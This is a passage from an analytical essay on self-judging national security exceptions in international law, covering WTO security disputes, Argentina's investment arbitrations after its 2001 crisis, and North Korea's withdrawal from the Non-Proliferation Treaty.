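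This was the first time a measure failed the plausibility test, which shows that the test does set some limit. But it was an easy case, because Saudi Arabia had refused to engage with Qatar's claims and never explained how failing to prosecute a pirate broadcaster protected its security. A government that offered even a weak explanation might pass.

### American steel and aluminium

In March 2018 the United States imposed duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium from most countries, under a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department had argued that the armed forces and critical infrastructure need steel, that imports were closing American mills, and that the remaining mills should run at about 80% of capacity. Sweden made much the same argument about shoes in 1975, although steel has a more obvious military use. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each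 brought a complaint, and the same three panelists decided all four on 9 December 2022, as Raja reported in *Trade* (2022).

The United States mostly argued that nobody could review its claim. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) points out that the United States argued only in its closing statements that it had acted in time of an emergency, and that the complainants objected to how late this was. The claimed emergency was the world's excess steelmaking capacity. The United States cited 2018 statements from the G7 and an OECD meeting that expressed concern about the problem.

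In its report on China's complaint, the WTO (2022) panel noted that these statements covered many economic subjects and called mainly for cooperation. It held that the evidence did not establish an emergency in international relations. The panels ruled only on subparagraph (iii), so the potentially much broader exception for goods that supply a military establishment remains untested.

The failed claim had one legal effect, which was to exempt the duties from the WTO's rules on safeguards, temporary restrictions that protect an industry from a surge of imports. The complainants had argued that the duties were safeguards, but the panels held that those rules did not apply because the United States had acted under Article XXI. China had meanwhile imposed retaliatory tariffs, and the United States won a separate case against them, according to *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, an analysis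 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### How grave must an emergency be?

The Hong Kong case dealt in more detail with what counts as an emergency. In July 2020, after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, the US president declared that the territory was no longer autonomous enough for separate treatment under certain American laws. As a result, goods made there had to be labelled "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained that the requirement was discriminatory.

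The WTO panel, reporting on 21 December 2022, defined an emergency as a situation "of the utmost gravity" that amounts to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states (paragraph 7.304). It placed these relations on a scale from friendly to completely ruptured. Most political tensions, even serious ones, fall short of an emergency.

Under this approach a panel assesses how far relations have deteriorated, but not who caused the deterioration or whether the accusations behind it are true. The emergency need not arise in the invoking state's own territory or in its relations with the complainant. The 2019 panel had suggested that an emergency must always involve defence or public order. The Hong Kong panel expected that it normally would but did not require it, though its test demands a more severe crisis than the 2019 panel's did.

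The United States submitted laws, official reports, press articles and statements by other governments. The European Union told the panel that there were significant signs of an emergency, and Canada said that its own concerns about Hong Kong were relevant. China replied that its measures in Hong Kong had nothing to do with other countries' security.

The panel accepted that the events had caused serious international concern and that several governments had suspended extradition or eased immigration from Hong Kong. But much of the relationship between the United States and Hong Kong continued as before. The United States still had agreements with Hong Kong on taxation, parcel delivery and air services, and Congress had expressly excluded import restrictions from a 2020 sanctions law. Apart from the labels and some export controls, trade was largely unchanged. No government had cut off relations,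 as Saudi Arabia had with Qatar, and the UN General Assembly had not recognized an armed conflict, as it had in Ukraine. The panel concluded that the United States had not demonstrated an emergency.

The strongest American criticism of these rulings is about timing. Ambassador María Pagán told WTO members in January 2023 that governments must anticipate threats, and that the panels would let a state act "only... when it is too late". In the same statement, published in the US Trade Representative's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO* (2023), she asked whether the United States should have taken harsher measures to justify this one. The question is fair, because the panel counted American restraint as evidence against an emergency, whereas Saudi Arabia's total break with Qatar had counted in Saudi Arabia's favour. Together, the two reports give governments some incentive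 to escalate.

The criticism is less convincing when applied to preparing for war. The Hong Kong panel accepted that the drafters had in mind emergencies like the war in Europe before the United States joined it, so a state need not wait until it is attacked itself. Subparagraphs (i) and (ii), on nuclear materials and military supplies, do not require an emergency. But the exception offers little help to a government that wants to restrict ordinary trade over a danger that has not yet disrupted relations between states.

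### Appeals that nobody can hear

The Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, used to hear appeals from governments that lost panel cases. Once an appeal ended and members adopted the report, the winner could eventually obtain permission to retaliate if the loser did not comply. But the United States has refused to agree to new appointments since 2016, and the Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019. According to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), all seven seats were vacant at the end of 2022 and 25 disputes were awaiting appeals.

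Members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so the losing member can now block a ruling indefinitely by appealing. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains that this is so valuable to the loser because WTO remedies apply only to the future, and only after the full process has ended. In April 2020, nineteen members announced a substitute that sends their appeals to arbitration, but it binds only the members that join.

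The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong reports in January 2023. In its notice in the Türkiye case, the United States (2023) declared that national security questions were political and not open to review. The American delegation added that it was not asking the WTO to re-examine its security decisions. Kanth reported in *WTO* (2023) that China and Türkiye said the United States was appealing "into the void". CGTN (2023), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that all five complainants had asked members to adopt the reports.

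Several parallel disputes ended by agreement:

| Complaint | Panel's finding on security | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia | One measure passed and one failed | Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020; the parties ended the case in April 2022 |
| China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye against the US (metals) | No emergency | The US appealed in January 2023 |
| Hong Kong against the US (labels) | No emergency | The US appealed in January 2023 |
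| European Union against the US (metals) | None | The parties moved the case to arbitration and suspended it indefinitely |
| India against the US (metals) | None | The parties reached a settlement in 2023 |

USTR still classes Norway's case, in *Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products*, and Hong Kong's, in *Origin Marking Requirement*, as pending.

Qatar had tried to avoid the same deadlock by proposing to send Saudi Arabia's appeal to arbitration, in a proposal reproduced in *Ad Hoc Appeal Arbitration under DSU Article 25* (2020). A political settlement ended the dispute instead. The Gulf states reconciled at a summit in January 2021, Qatar agreed to drop its legal cases, and Saudi Arabia lifted its ban on beIN that October, according to VOC FM's *Qatar, Saudi Arabia withdraw WTO legal disputes amid regional reconciliation*.

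### The American proposals of 2024 to 2026

After blocking the rulings, the United States sought to change the rule behind them by having members adopt an authoritative interpretation, a formal statement of what a WTO provision means. Adoption requires a three-quarters majority, or 125 of the 166 members, and the WTO's founding agreement forbids using an interpretation to get around the harder amendment procedure. Opponents could reasonably argue that a statement reversing seven panel reports is in effect an amendment.

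The first version, in December 2024, would have barred review of a security claim but left the injured state a way to seek compensation. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* quotes the key passage, which directs that state to bring a "non-violation" complaint. The complaining member accepts, at least for argument's sake, that the measure is lawful, but argues that the measure has taken away a benefit the member could reasonably expect from the agreement. If the complaint succeeds, the other government may keep the measure but should offer some adjustment, such as lower tariffs on other goods.

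The 2024 proposal is an attractive compromise. A government could act on its own judgment, without proving anything to a tribunal, but it might owe compensation for doing so. That would deter a government considering something like Sweden's shoe quota more than it would deter one at war. The proposal also fits the American delegate's assurance to Australia in 1947 and the later Dutch cap on American flour.

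A non-violation complaint faces two difficulties. The complainant must show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure, and the respondent could argue that everyone who signs a treaty with a self-judging exception should anticipate its use. The losing party could also block the ruling by appealing it, as with other panel rulings, because the Appellate Body currently has no members to hear appeals.

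In December 2025 the United States repeated its demand for an interpretation that would stop panels from second-guessing security decisions. In the same paper, it objected to another kind of self-judgment. WTO members can declare themselves developing countries and claim more lenient rules, and the United States wanted objective criteria for deciding who qualifies. It answered the charge of inconsistency by arguing that development is measurable, whereas only a government can assess, on behalf of its society, what its essential security interests are and what protecting them requires. That argument is strong for interests and necessity, which the 2019 panel had largely left to the state anyway, but weak for emergencies, since whether two governments have broken off relations is at least as easy to observe as whether a country is developed.

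The United States put forward the fullest version in March 2026, shortly before the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé. In paragraph 62 of document WT/GC/W/998, it proposed that each member should determine both whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. An adjudicator "would not review that invocation" and would only note it in its report. Russia had asked for the same thing in 2019. The proposal covers the security exceptions for goods, services and intellectual property but does not mention non-violation complaints. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals* asks whether the Trump administration still regards such complaints as the proper remedy. If it does not, the proposal would remove the legal limit on security claims without giving affected members a remedy in its place.

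### Is litigation over security futile?

The March 2026 paper argues in paragraphs 60 and 61 that litigating security is futile, because no ruling will change a government's view of what its security requires and no government should be expected to withdraw a measure it considers essential. If a minister sincerely believes that a trade restriction protects the country, a WTO panel of three trade specialists is unlikely to persuade the minister otherwise, and a minister who complied against that belief would be failing in a basic duty. The ruling then achieves nothing for the complainant, and open defiance of it damages the WTO's authority in ordinary disputes where governments might have complied. On this view, the WTO should stay out of security disputes so that it remains useful for everything else.

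The record since 2019 gives the argument considerable support. After the steel ruling, the United States said it did not intend to remove the duties, according to FX Empire's *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified*. It said the same about the Hong Kong labels. Saudi Arabia lifted its ban on beIN after a political settlement that covered far more than television. The rulings also did not settle matters between governments. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022) doubted that Norway, Switzerland or Türkiye would use their victories to justify countermeasures. Three days after the steel reports, China opened a new dispute over American measures on semiconductors, the kind of escalation the United States had warned about.

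But the rulings were futile partly because the United States disabled the appeals system and then stopped the reports from taking effect by filing appeals that could not be heard. As a result, nobody knows how it would have responded to lawful retaliation by five trading partners. The argument also assumes that the minister is sincere. A ruling matters most when the security claim is a cover for something else, and in such cases a government may well back down once the claim becomes expensive, as the American admission over dairy imports in 1951 suggests.

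The United States has an interest in that protection too. At the January 2023 meeting where it rejected the steel and Hong Kong reports, it supported an EU request for a panel on China's trade restrictions against Lithuania, calling the restrictions coercive. Under the interpretation the United States now proposes, China could end such a case by saying that the restrictions protected its essential security.

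The 2019 limit has held up well in law. Later panels disagreed about the definition of an emergency but not about their power to decide whether one existed, and the Hong Kong panel used the Saudi ruling as a benchmark even though members had never adopted it. However, the only report on the exception that members have adopted since the WTO began is the one that Russia won. In practice, the limit has forced governments to argue about facts they would rather not discuss and has given complainants a public finding in their favour, but it has not made any losing government withdraw a measure. It may have discouraged weaker claims that never reached a panel, but there is no good way to count those.

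### The 2026 import surcharge

The United States has left at least one emergency measure open to review. In February 2026 it introduced a temporary 10% surcharge on imports and notified the WTO under Article XII of the GATT, which lets a member restrict imports to protect its balance of payments, broadly the money flowing into and out of the country. The surcharge was expected to end in July.

Governments can invoke Article XII, another escape clause, when their monetary reserves are threatened, which outsiders can check against published figures. A committee of WTO members reviews the measure using financial data from the International Monetary Fund, and the government must relax its restrictions as conditions improve. Article XXI has no such committee and does not require an end date. The steel duties of March 2018 were still in force when the panels ruled on them more than four years later.

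## Argentina's financial crisis: what happened when tribunals judged the emergency

WTO panels let a government judge for itself whether a security measure is necessary. The words "it considers" give it this discretion under the GATT, but Article XI of the investment treaty that the United States and Argentina signed in November 1991 lacks them. The article exempts measures "necessary for the maintenance of public order" or for the protection of a party's essential security interests. The treaty also lets investors bring claims directly against the government at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that sets up a new tribunal of three arbitrators for each case.

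After Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, American investors brought claims over the government's response. Five tribunals ruled on Article XI between 2005 and 2008, and they disagreed about what the clause required and whether Argentina had met it.

### The collapse and the Emergency Law

Argentina privatized its gas industry in the early 1990s, when the law fixed the peso at one US dollar. Foreign buyers understood the new companies' licences to mean that tariffs would be calculated in dollars and adjusted every six months in line with American producer prices. CMS, an American energy company, said it had relied on those terms when it paid almost $175 million for 29% of a pipeline company.

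A deep recession followed. In 2000 the government persuaded the gas companies to postpone their increases, and an Argentine court then froze them. On 1 December 2001 the government restricted withdrawals from bank accounts to prevent a run on the banks. According to the ICSID decision in the LG&E case, around that time the central bank lost 40% of its liquid reserves in three months, unemployment reached almost 25%, and a quarter of the population could not afford enough food. Tens of people died in riots and looting. The president resigned, several successors took office and left within days, and the country defaulted on its debt.

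Officials drafted the Emergency Law in six days, and it took effect on 6 January 2002. It abolished the fixed exchange rate, converted gas tariffs into pesos at one to the dollar, and stopped adjusting them for American prices. The peso then lost about two thirds of its value, while the pipeline company still owed its lenders dollars. The government planned to renegotiate the licences later. It had declared the emergency until December 2003, but kept extending the deadline.

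### The customary defence and the CMS award

Argentina relied on two defences that are easy to confuse. One was Article XI of the treaty. The other was necessity under customary law, the defence that Hungary had raised over its dam. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, set out the conditions for this defence in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001. A state may plead necessity only if:

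- breaking the obligation was the "only way" to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
- the breach did not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community;
- the obligation itself does not rule out the defence;
- the state did not contribute to the emergency.

A state that meets all these conditions may still have to pay compensation, a question that Article 27 leaves open.

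The ICSID tribunal in the CMS case gave the first ruling in May 2005. It rejected Argentina's argument that Article XI was self-judging and that arbitrators could review only whether Argentina had acted in good faith. It reasoned that states that want the right to judge for themselves write it into the treaty, as they had in the GATT. It then applied the conditions of Article 25. It found that the crisis was severe but fell short of total economic and social collapse. Economists disagreed about the alternatives, which included adopting the dollar and subsidizing the people worst affected, but the tribunal held that the Emergency Law was not the only way because alternatives existed. It also found that Argentina's own policies since the 1980s had contributed substantially to the crisis. The tribunal awarded CMS $133.2 million and added that Argentina would have owed compensation even if its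 defence had succeeded.

This is an extremely hard test for any economic policy to pass, since some economist would nearly always have preferred a different one. The tribunal's best argument for strictness was that investors need a treaty most in bad times, so an exemption for bad times could defeat the treaty's purpose. But the two governments had agreed to both the protections and Article XI, and a test that almost no government can pass leaves the exemption with very little purpose.

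### LG&E: the same crisis, excused for 17 months

In October 2006 the LG&E tribunal reached nearly the opposite result in a claim by another American investor in Argentine gas. It agreed that Article XI was not self-judging, but it asked two simpler questions: whether conditions in Argentina entitled the state to use the clause, and whether its measures were necessary to maintain order or protect its essential security. On conditions, the tribunal held that an economic collapse can be as serious as a military invasion. On necessity, it accepted that a state may have several possible responses to an emergency. Argentina therefore had to show only that a swift measure covering the whole economy was a legitimate response, and the tribunal found that it was.

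The tribunal discussed Article 25 only as additional support, and here too it disagreed with the CMS award. It expected the investors to prove that Argentina had helped cause the crisis, and it found no serious evidence that Argentina had.

The LG&E award is most useful because it dated the emergency. The tribunal excused Argentina from 1 December 2001, when it restricted bank withdrawals, until 26 April 2003, which the tribunal gave as the date of President Kirchner's election. LG&E had to bear its own losses from that period. From 27 April 2003, Argentina had to restore the tariff system or pay compensation. The tribunal did not accept the repeated extensions of the Emergency Law as proof that the emergency continued. It remarked that since 1901 Argentina had spent more time under declared emergencies than outside them. Under a wholly self-judging clause, only the government could have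 decided when the emergency ended.

The tribunal also said, less convincingly, that a good faith review would not differ significantly from the full review it had carried out. The ICJ's treatment of France two years later suggests otherwise, since the Court did not ask whether handing over the file would have done any harm.

Reinisch (2006) asked in *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration* whether the split between the two rulings had been necessary. Differences between the arbitrators cannot fully explain it, because Francisco Rezek, a Brazilian judge, sat on both tribunals and signed both rulings.

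### Enron and Sempra: the error over Article XI

The next two tribunals followed the CMS decision. Enron won $106.2 million in May 2007, and Sempra, another energy company, won $128 million that September. Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over both cases, as he had over CMS. The Sempra tribunal stated the approach most plainly. It took the definition of necessity from customary law because the treaty did not provide one, and it saw no need to examine Article XI separately because Argentina had failed the customary test.

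ICSID has no court of appeal. A losing party can ask a three-member committee to annul an award, but only on narrow grounds, such as a tribunal manifestly exceeding its powers, and an ordinary mistake of law is not enough. The committee in the CMS case included James Crawford, who had steered the articles on state responsibility through their final drafting. In September 2007 it concluded that the tribunal had made a "manifest error of law" by treating Article XI and the customary defence as the same thing, but it left the ruling on Article XI standing. *ICSID Annulment Committee Rules on the Relationship between Customary and Treaty Exceptions* (Kurtz, 2007) reports that the committee held that the tribunal had at least applied the clause, although "cryptically and defectively".

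The committee that annulled the Sempra award in June 2010 explained the error more fully in ICSID's *Sempra Energy International v. Argentina*. Article XI limits what the state promised, so a measure that falls under it breaks no obligation, while Article 25 excuses a breach that has already occurred. Similarly, a driver who unloads where a sign permits it needs no excuse, but one who stops illegally to avoid a collision does. A tribunal should therefore start with Article XI and turn to Article 25 only if the measure falls outside Article XI.

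Article XI also lacks Article 25's references to a "grave and imminent peril" and an "only way", and it does not exclude a state that contributed to its own crisis. The governments were free to agree on easier terms than customary law offers, even unwise ones. In the committee's view, the tribunal had let Article 25 override the treaty and so had failed to apply the governing law at all. The committee held that this was a manifest excess of powers and annulled the whole award, but it said the tribunal was entitled to find that Article XI was not self-judging.

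A month later, another committee annulled the Enron award on a different point. *Two Takes on the Enron ICSID Annulment Decision* (2010) stresses that the decision rested on how the tribunal had applied the customary test itself. The committee thought the tribunal had adopted an economist's opinion that other policies were available, without first deciding what "the only way" means in law.

The Sempra committee was right that the two rules differ, but its decision did not establish what "necessary" means in Article XI. Customary law is an obvious place for a tribunal to look for that meaning. Kurtz points out that on one of the two readings suggested by the CMS committee, a later tribunal could still require the state to show that its measure was the only way. The textual reading also has the drawback that, if Article XI ignores a state's contribution to its own crisis, a government that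 ruins its economy may use the clause against the investors it harmed. The WTO's 2019 panel left a similar gap when it declined to consider who was responsible for the emergency between Russia and Ukraine.

### Continental Casualty: a test borrowed from trade law

Continental Casualty, an Illinois insurer, had an Argentine subsidiary that held bank deposits, treasury bills and government bonds, which were meant to be safe but lost much of their value in the crisis. In September 2008 the tribunal hearing its claim took a third approach. According to IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2018), the tribunal rejected the customary standard and took its meaning of "necessary" from WTO cases on Article XX of the GATT, which lists general exceptions for purposes such as protecting health. In those cases a tribunal considers how much a measure contributes to its aim, and whether the government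 had a reasonably available alternative that would have achieved the same aim while departing less from its obligations.

This test is stricter than LG&E's because the state must justify rejecting alternatives, though a merely theoretical alternative does not defeat its claim. Argentina won on almost everything. *Continental Casualty Company v. the Argentine Republic* (Vis-Dunbar, 2008) reports that the investor sought $112 million and received $2.8 million plus interest.

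The table measures the time to each ruling from January 2002, when the Emergency Law took effect.

| Case | Test of necessity | Finding on the emergency | Sum awarded | Time to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | Customary: the only way | Not excused | $133.2 million; the award survived annulment proceedings | 3 years 4 months |
| LG&E | A legitimate response, though others existed | Excused for 17 months | $57.4 million, fixed in 2007 | 4 years 9 months |
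| Enron | Customary | Not excused | $106.2 million, annulled in 2010 | 5 years 4 months |
| Sempra | Customary | Not excused | $128 million, annulled in 2010 | 5 years 8 months |
| Continental Casualty | Trade law: no reasonable alternative | Mostly excused | $2.8 million | 6 years 8 months |

### Inconsistent and late

In January 2002, neither an Argentine minister nor an investor reading Article XI could have known whether the Emergency Law had to be the only possible response, a reasonable one, or the least harmful of the reasonable ones. The annulment proceedings added to the uncertainty. The CMS and Sempra tribunals reasoned in much the same way, and both annulment committees found the reasoning wrong, yet CMS kept its award while Sempra's, which was almost the same size, was annulled.

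The tribunals disagreed partly because each dispute has its own tribunal, no tribunal's decision binds the next, and no higher court can choose between them. A standing body would probably have settled on one test, though it might have been the wrong one. The other reason is that Article XI defines neither "necessary" nor "essential security interests". Desierto argues in *Necessity and "Supplementary Means of Interpretation" for Non-Precluded Measures* that the CMS, LG&E, Sempra and Continental Casualty tribunals all failed to interpret the clause properly under the Vienna Convention. But better interpretation can resolve only so much when the clause is that short. The two governments could have avoided much of the dispute by stating whether a measure must be the only one available and whether a state may invoke the clause in a crisis it helped to cause.

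The rulings also came long after the events. CMS got the quickest one partly because it had already begun its case in July 2001, over the earlier freeze on tariffs. The LG&E tribunal ruled in October 2006 that Argentina should have restored the tariffs in April 2003. An advantage of late review is that a government can act at once without asking permission. The delay is tolerable in investment law because the harm is financial, and an award with interest can make up for much of the wait. Late review would be far less useful under a treaty whose breach does damage that money cannot repair.

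### The return of "it considers"

The United States began writing self-judging clauses into its investment treaties before any of these awards. It had lost the Nicaragua case in 1986 over a treaty without the words "it considers". In 1992 it adopted a new model investment treaty and signed a treaty with Russia that never entered into force. Both made clear that each party would judge its own security needs. The 2004 model treaty protects measures that a party "considers necessary" for its essential security interests.

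The change hurt Argentina. The United States later maintained that its older treaties were self-judging too, as a State Department official wrote in 2006. But the LG&E tribunal held that the two governments' understanding in 1991 was what mattered, and it treated the explicit change of 1992 as evidence that the earlier wording was not self-judging. A government that rewrites a clause for future treaties may therefore weaken its claim to the same right under the old ones.

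The 2006 trade agreement with Peru went furthest, as its footnote requires tribunals to accept any invocation. The American government wanted this because Congress had opposed a Dubai company's takeover of operations at several American ports early that year, and critics feared that trade agreements would let foreign firms sue over such refusals. Global Trade Watch (2006), a division of the American advocacy group Public Citizen, objected that a government can raise a security exception only as a defence, after an investor has taken it to a tribunal. USTR's *Peru TPA Facts* replied that no tribunal could second-guess the country's assessment of its security, and cited the footnote along with new wording on ports. Unlike the GATT, the Peru agreement has no list of wars, emergencies or military goods, so a tribunal has no factual condition to check.

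The first known award on such a footnote came in 2024, under the matching clause in the US agreement with Colombia. American investors led by Angel Seda had sought $350 million after Colombia took land that it linked to drug trafficking, according to Mealey's *ICSID Rejects $350M Claim Against Colombia Citing Its National Security Defense* (2024). IISD's *Colombia successfully invokes essential security interest exception* explains that the tribunal held it had to interpret the clause even to determine whether the clause put the matter beyond its review. The tribunal found the exception self-judging but still reviewed whether Colombia had invoked it in good faith. It concluded that Colombia had, and dismissed the whole case. Under the 1991 wording, Colombia would have had to prove that taking the land was necessary.

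## North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT provides no tribunal to decide whether a state may leave it, whereas investors could take Argentina to arbitration and Ukraine could demand a WTO panel against Russia. Under the 1968 treaty, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting of nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). North Korea joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect, and declared itself out of the treaty in January 2003. No state had left before, and governments have never formally settled whether North Korea left lawfully.

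### What Article X.1 requires

A party may withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and the notice must state the events that "it regards as" having jeopardized those interests.

The clause lets the state decide whether the grounds for withdrawal exist, and the words "it regards as" extend that discretion to the statement of reasons. But the state must decide that extraordinary events connected with the spread of nuclear weapons have already put its supreme interests at risk. A government that was merely tired of inspections could not honestly claim this. The state has no such discretion over notice, because anyone can check whether it sent the letter, to whom and when.

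### How the negotiators arrived at the wording

Most of the NPT's withdrawal clause comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), Bunn and Timerbaev, two of the NPT's negotiators, recount that Britain and the United States had first proposed a more detailed clause for the test ban treaty. Their draft of August 1962 listed particular grounds for withdrawal, such as a violation by another party, or a nuclear test by a state outside the treaty that might endanger the withdrawing state's security. A state that wanted to withdraw could also request a conference of all the parties to "assess the significance of the situation".

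American negotiators needed a withdrawal clause to get the test ban treaty through the Senate, where some members might want to resume testing if China, which was outside the treaty, started. China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any country could drop a treaty that had come to threaten its supreme interests, and he wanted no wording that hinted at China. The two governments compromised on "extraordinary events", a phrase that is vague partly because they wanted to refer to China without naming it.

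When the superpowers reused the withdrawal clause for the NPT, they added requirements that a departing state notify the Security Council and state its reasons. Both requirements stayed in the treaty despite objections from Brazil and Romania. Brazil argued that the Council's task was keeping the peace, not "participating in the mechanism of withdrawal from any treaty", and that some Council members might not belong to the NPT. Romania proposed deleting the statement of reasons, since only the departing government could judge what belonged in it. The American delegate answered that the Council ought to discuss anything that could affect international security. In March 1968 the Soviet delegate added that the Council would do its work better if it heard the reasons from the departing state itself.

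Other governments wanted to change the grounds for withdrawal, as Nielsen and Simpson record in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (2004). Egypt, which wanted the tightest limit, objected to giving each state "absolute discretionary power" over its own exit. It would have allowed a state to leave only if someone had broken the treaty or if one state had supplied nuclear weapons to another. Burma wanted to name the nuclear powers' failure to disarm as a ground. Brazil and Nigeria wanted to make withdrawal easier. Brazil's version covered circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" a state's supreme interest, and one of Nigeria's covered "important international developments" likely to harm its national interests. The negotiators adopted none of these proposals.

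The failed proposals help to interpret the final text. A state should be able to point to something that has already happened, because Brazil's "may arise" was left out. That event need not be a violation, since Egypt's proposed limit was also left out. American officials emphasized violations by other parties as a reason for leaving, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk also mentioned the outbreak of wars and the dissolution of NATO, which particularly worried West Germany and Italy. The discretion was therefore deliberate. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the negotiators imagined a departing state reacting to someone else's misconduct, and gave little thought to one that left without any violation by a member or threatening act by an outsider.

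### 1993: the inspectors' findings and the first notice

North Korea joined the NPT under pressure from the Soviet Union, which made membership a condition of supplying power reactors but never built them. North Korea did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. On 4 May it sent the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990.

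Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from separating it. If both came from a single batch of fuel, they should have matched each other and the fuel's recorded history in the reactor. From July 1992 the inspectors found that they did not match. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency could not rule out that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, whether "grams or kilograms".

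The IAEA wanted to examine two sites at the Nyongbyon research centre that it believed were connected with nuclear waste. Its officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building, but later information indicated that it also had an underground level. North Korea replied that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party, meaning American intelligence. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, formally requested access under a provision for special inspections, which go beyond routine inspections. On 25 February the agency's board declared access "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month.

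North Korea announced its withdrawal on 12 March and gave two reasons. The United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a joint military exercise that North Korea called "a nuclear war rehearsal", and IAEA officials had, it said, abandoned their impartiality by demanding to inspect its military sites. These reasons also served as negotiating terms, since North Korea said its position would not change until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the agency became impartial again.

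Blix replied the same day that safeguards remained in force during the notice period. North Korea still refused to admit inspectors, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. Russia, Britain and the United States, the depositaries that keep the treaty's official texts, issued a joint statement that day. The three governments questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993, *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*). They urged it to retract the announcement but did not declare the notice invalid.

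The UN Security Council's response was milder still. In the *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1993), dated 8 April, members expressed concern and encouraged the IAEA to keep consulting North Korea. They offered no opinion on North Korea's reasons for withdrawing, although the treaty's drafters had required states to send their reasons to the Council so that it could consider them. Bunn and Rhinelander report in *NPT Withdrawal* that most members appeared ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China was opposed. The Council's resolution called on North Korea to permit inspections but did not require it to.

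The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea in New York. Quinones (2008), the American note-taker, recalls in *VOA Note #13* that officials in Washington feared other countries would also pull out. The Americans wanted North Korea to promise to remain in the treaty. On 11 June, after hours of argument, the North Korean diplomat Li Yong-ho suggested the word "suspend", and the Americans accepted it. In the two countries' *Joint Statement* (1993), North Korea "decided unilaterally to suspend as long as it considers necessary" its withdrawal from the treaty. The suspension came one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect (*Arms Control Today*, *Reprieve but not a pardon*).

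The pause was self-judging too, since under its wording only North Korea could say when it was no longer necessary. The notice period was meant to protect every party to the treaty, but only one of them had negotiated the pause with North Korea. Quinones also writes that in a private conversation after the press conference, the chief North Korean negotiator, Kang Sok-ju, said that his country's military would never accept a "special inspection". The chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, agreed not to use the term in any future agreement. North Korea had therefore won a concession on the demand that led it to threaten withdrawal.

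### Nine years of suspended notice

North Korea soon claimed that the suspension had also reduced its duties. North Korea (1994) told the Security Council that it had a special status, under which it owed no routine inspections and would allow only those needed to continue the existing monitoring. At the end of March, the UN Security Council (1994) called on North Korea to let inspectors finish their work as a step towards fulfilling its safeguards obligations, which implied that those obligations still applied.

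In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor without inspectors present, although the IAEA had said they needed to be there to reconstruct the reactor's history. The United States seriously considered military action. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter in June defused the crisis, and North Korea and the United States concluded the *Agreed Framework* (1994) that October. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production and remain a party to the NPT. In return, the United States promised to organize the construction of two power reactors and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was finished. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete.

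The freeze on plutonium lasted until 2002, but the reactors fell years behind schedule. That October, American officials told North Korea that they had evidence of a uranium enrichment programme, another route to a bomb. North Korea seemed at first to admit it but later denied it. In November the United States decided to stop the oil deliveries. The *Letter from the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), sent to the IAEA on 12 December, gave the halt in deliveries as the reason for lifting the freeze the next day. North Korea then told the inspectors to leave.

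### January 2003: one day of notice

On 10 January 2003 the North Korean government declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal from the NPT". Its statement, published as KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), complained that President Bush had placed the country in an "axis of evil", that the United States had targeted it for pre-emptive nuclear attack and cut off its oil, and that the IAEA was an American servant. North Korea also said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons.

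UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003) reports that the Council's president received a letter of notification that morning. North Korea counted the time between 12 March and 11 June 1993 towards the three-month notice period, so by its reckoning only one day remained. It said that it would be free of both the treaty and safeguards on 11 January.

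### Can a state pause its notice and revive it?

Article X does not mention suspending a notice of withdrawal. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but North Korea had been careful to suspend its notice instead. It could point out that the United States, a depositary of the treaty, had agreed to the word "suspend". In a longer defence on 22 January, the state news agency KCNA (2003) added that American and IAEA officials had acknowledged the country's "unique status" during the suspension.

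This argument is weak. The three-month notice period gives the Council and the other parties time to respond, and they lose that time if a state can suspend its notice and use the last day ten years later. The United States could not give up that protection on behalf of nearly 190 other parties. North Korea had also promised in 1994 to remain in the treaty, which is hard to reconcile with keeping its withdrawal permanently one day from taking effect.

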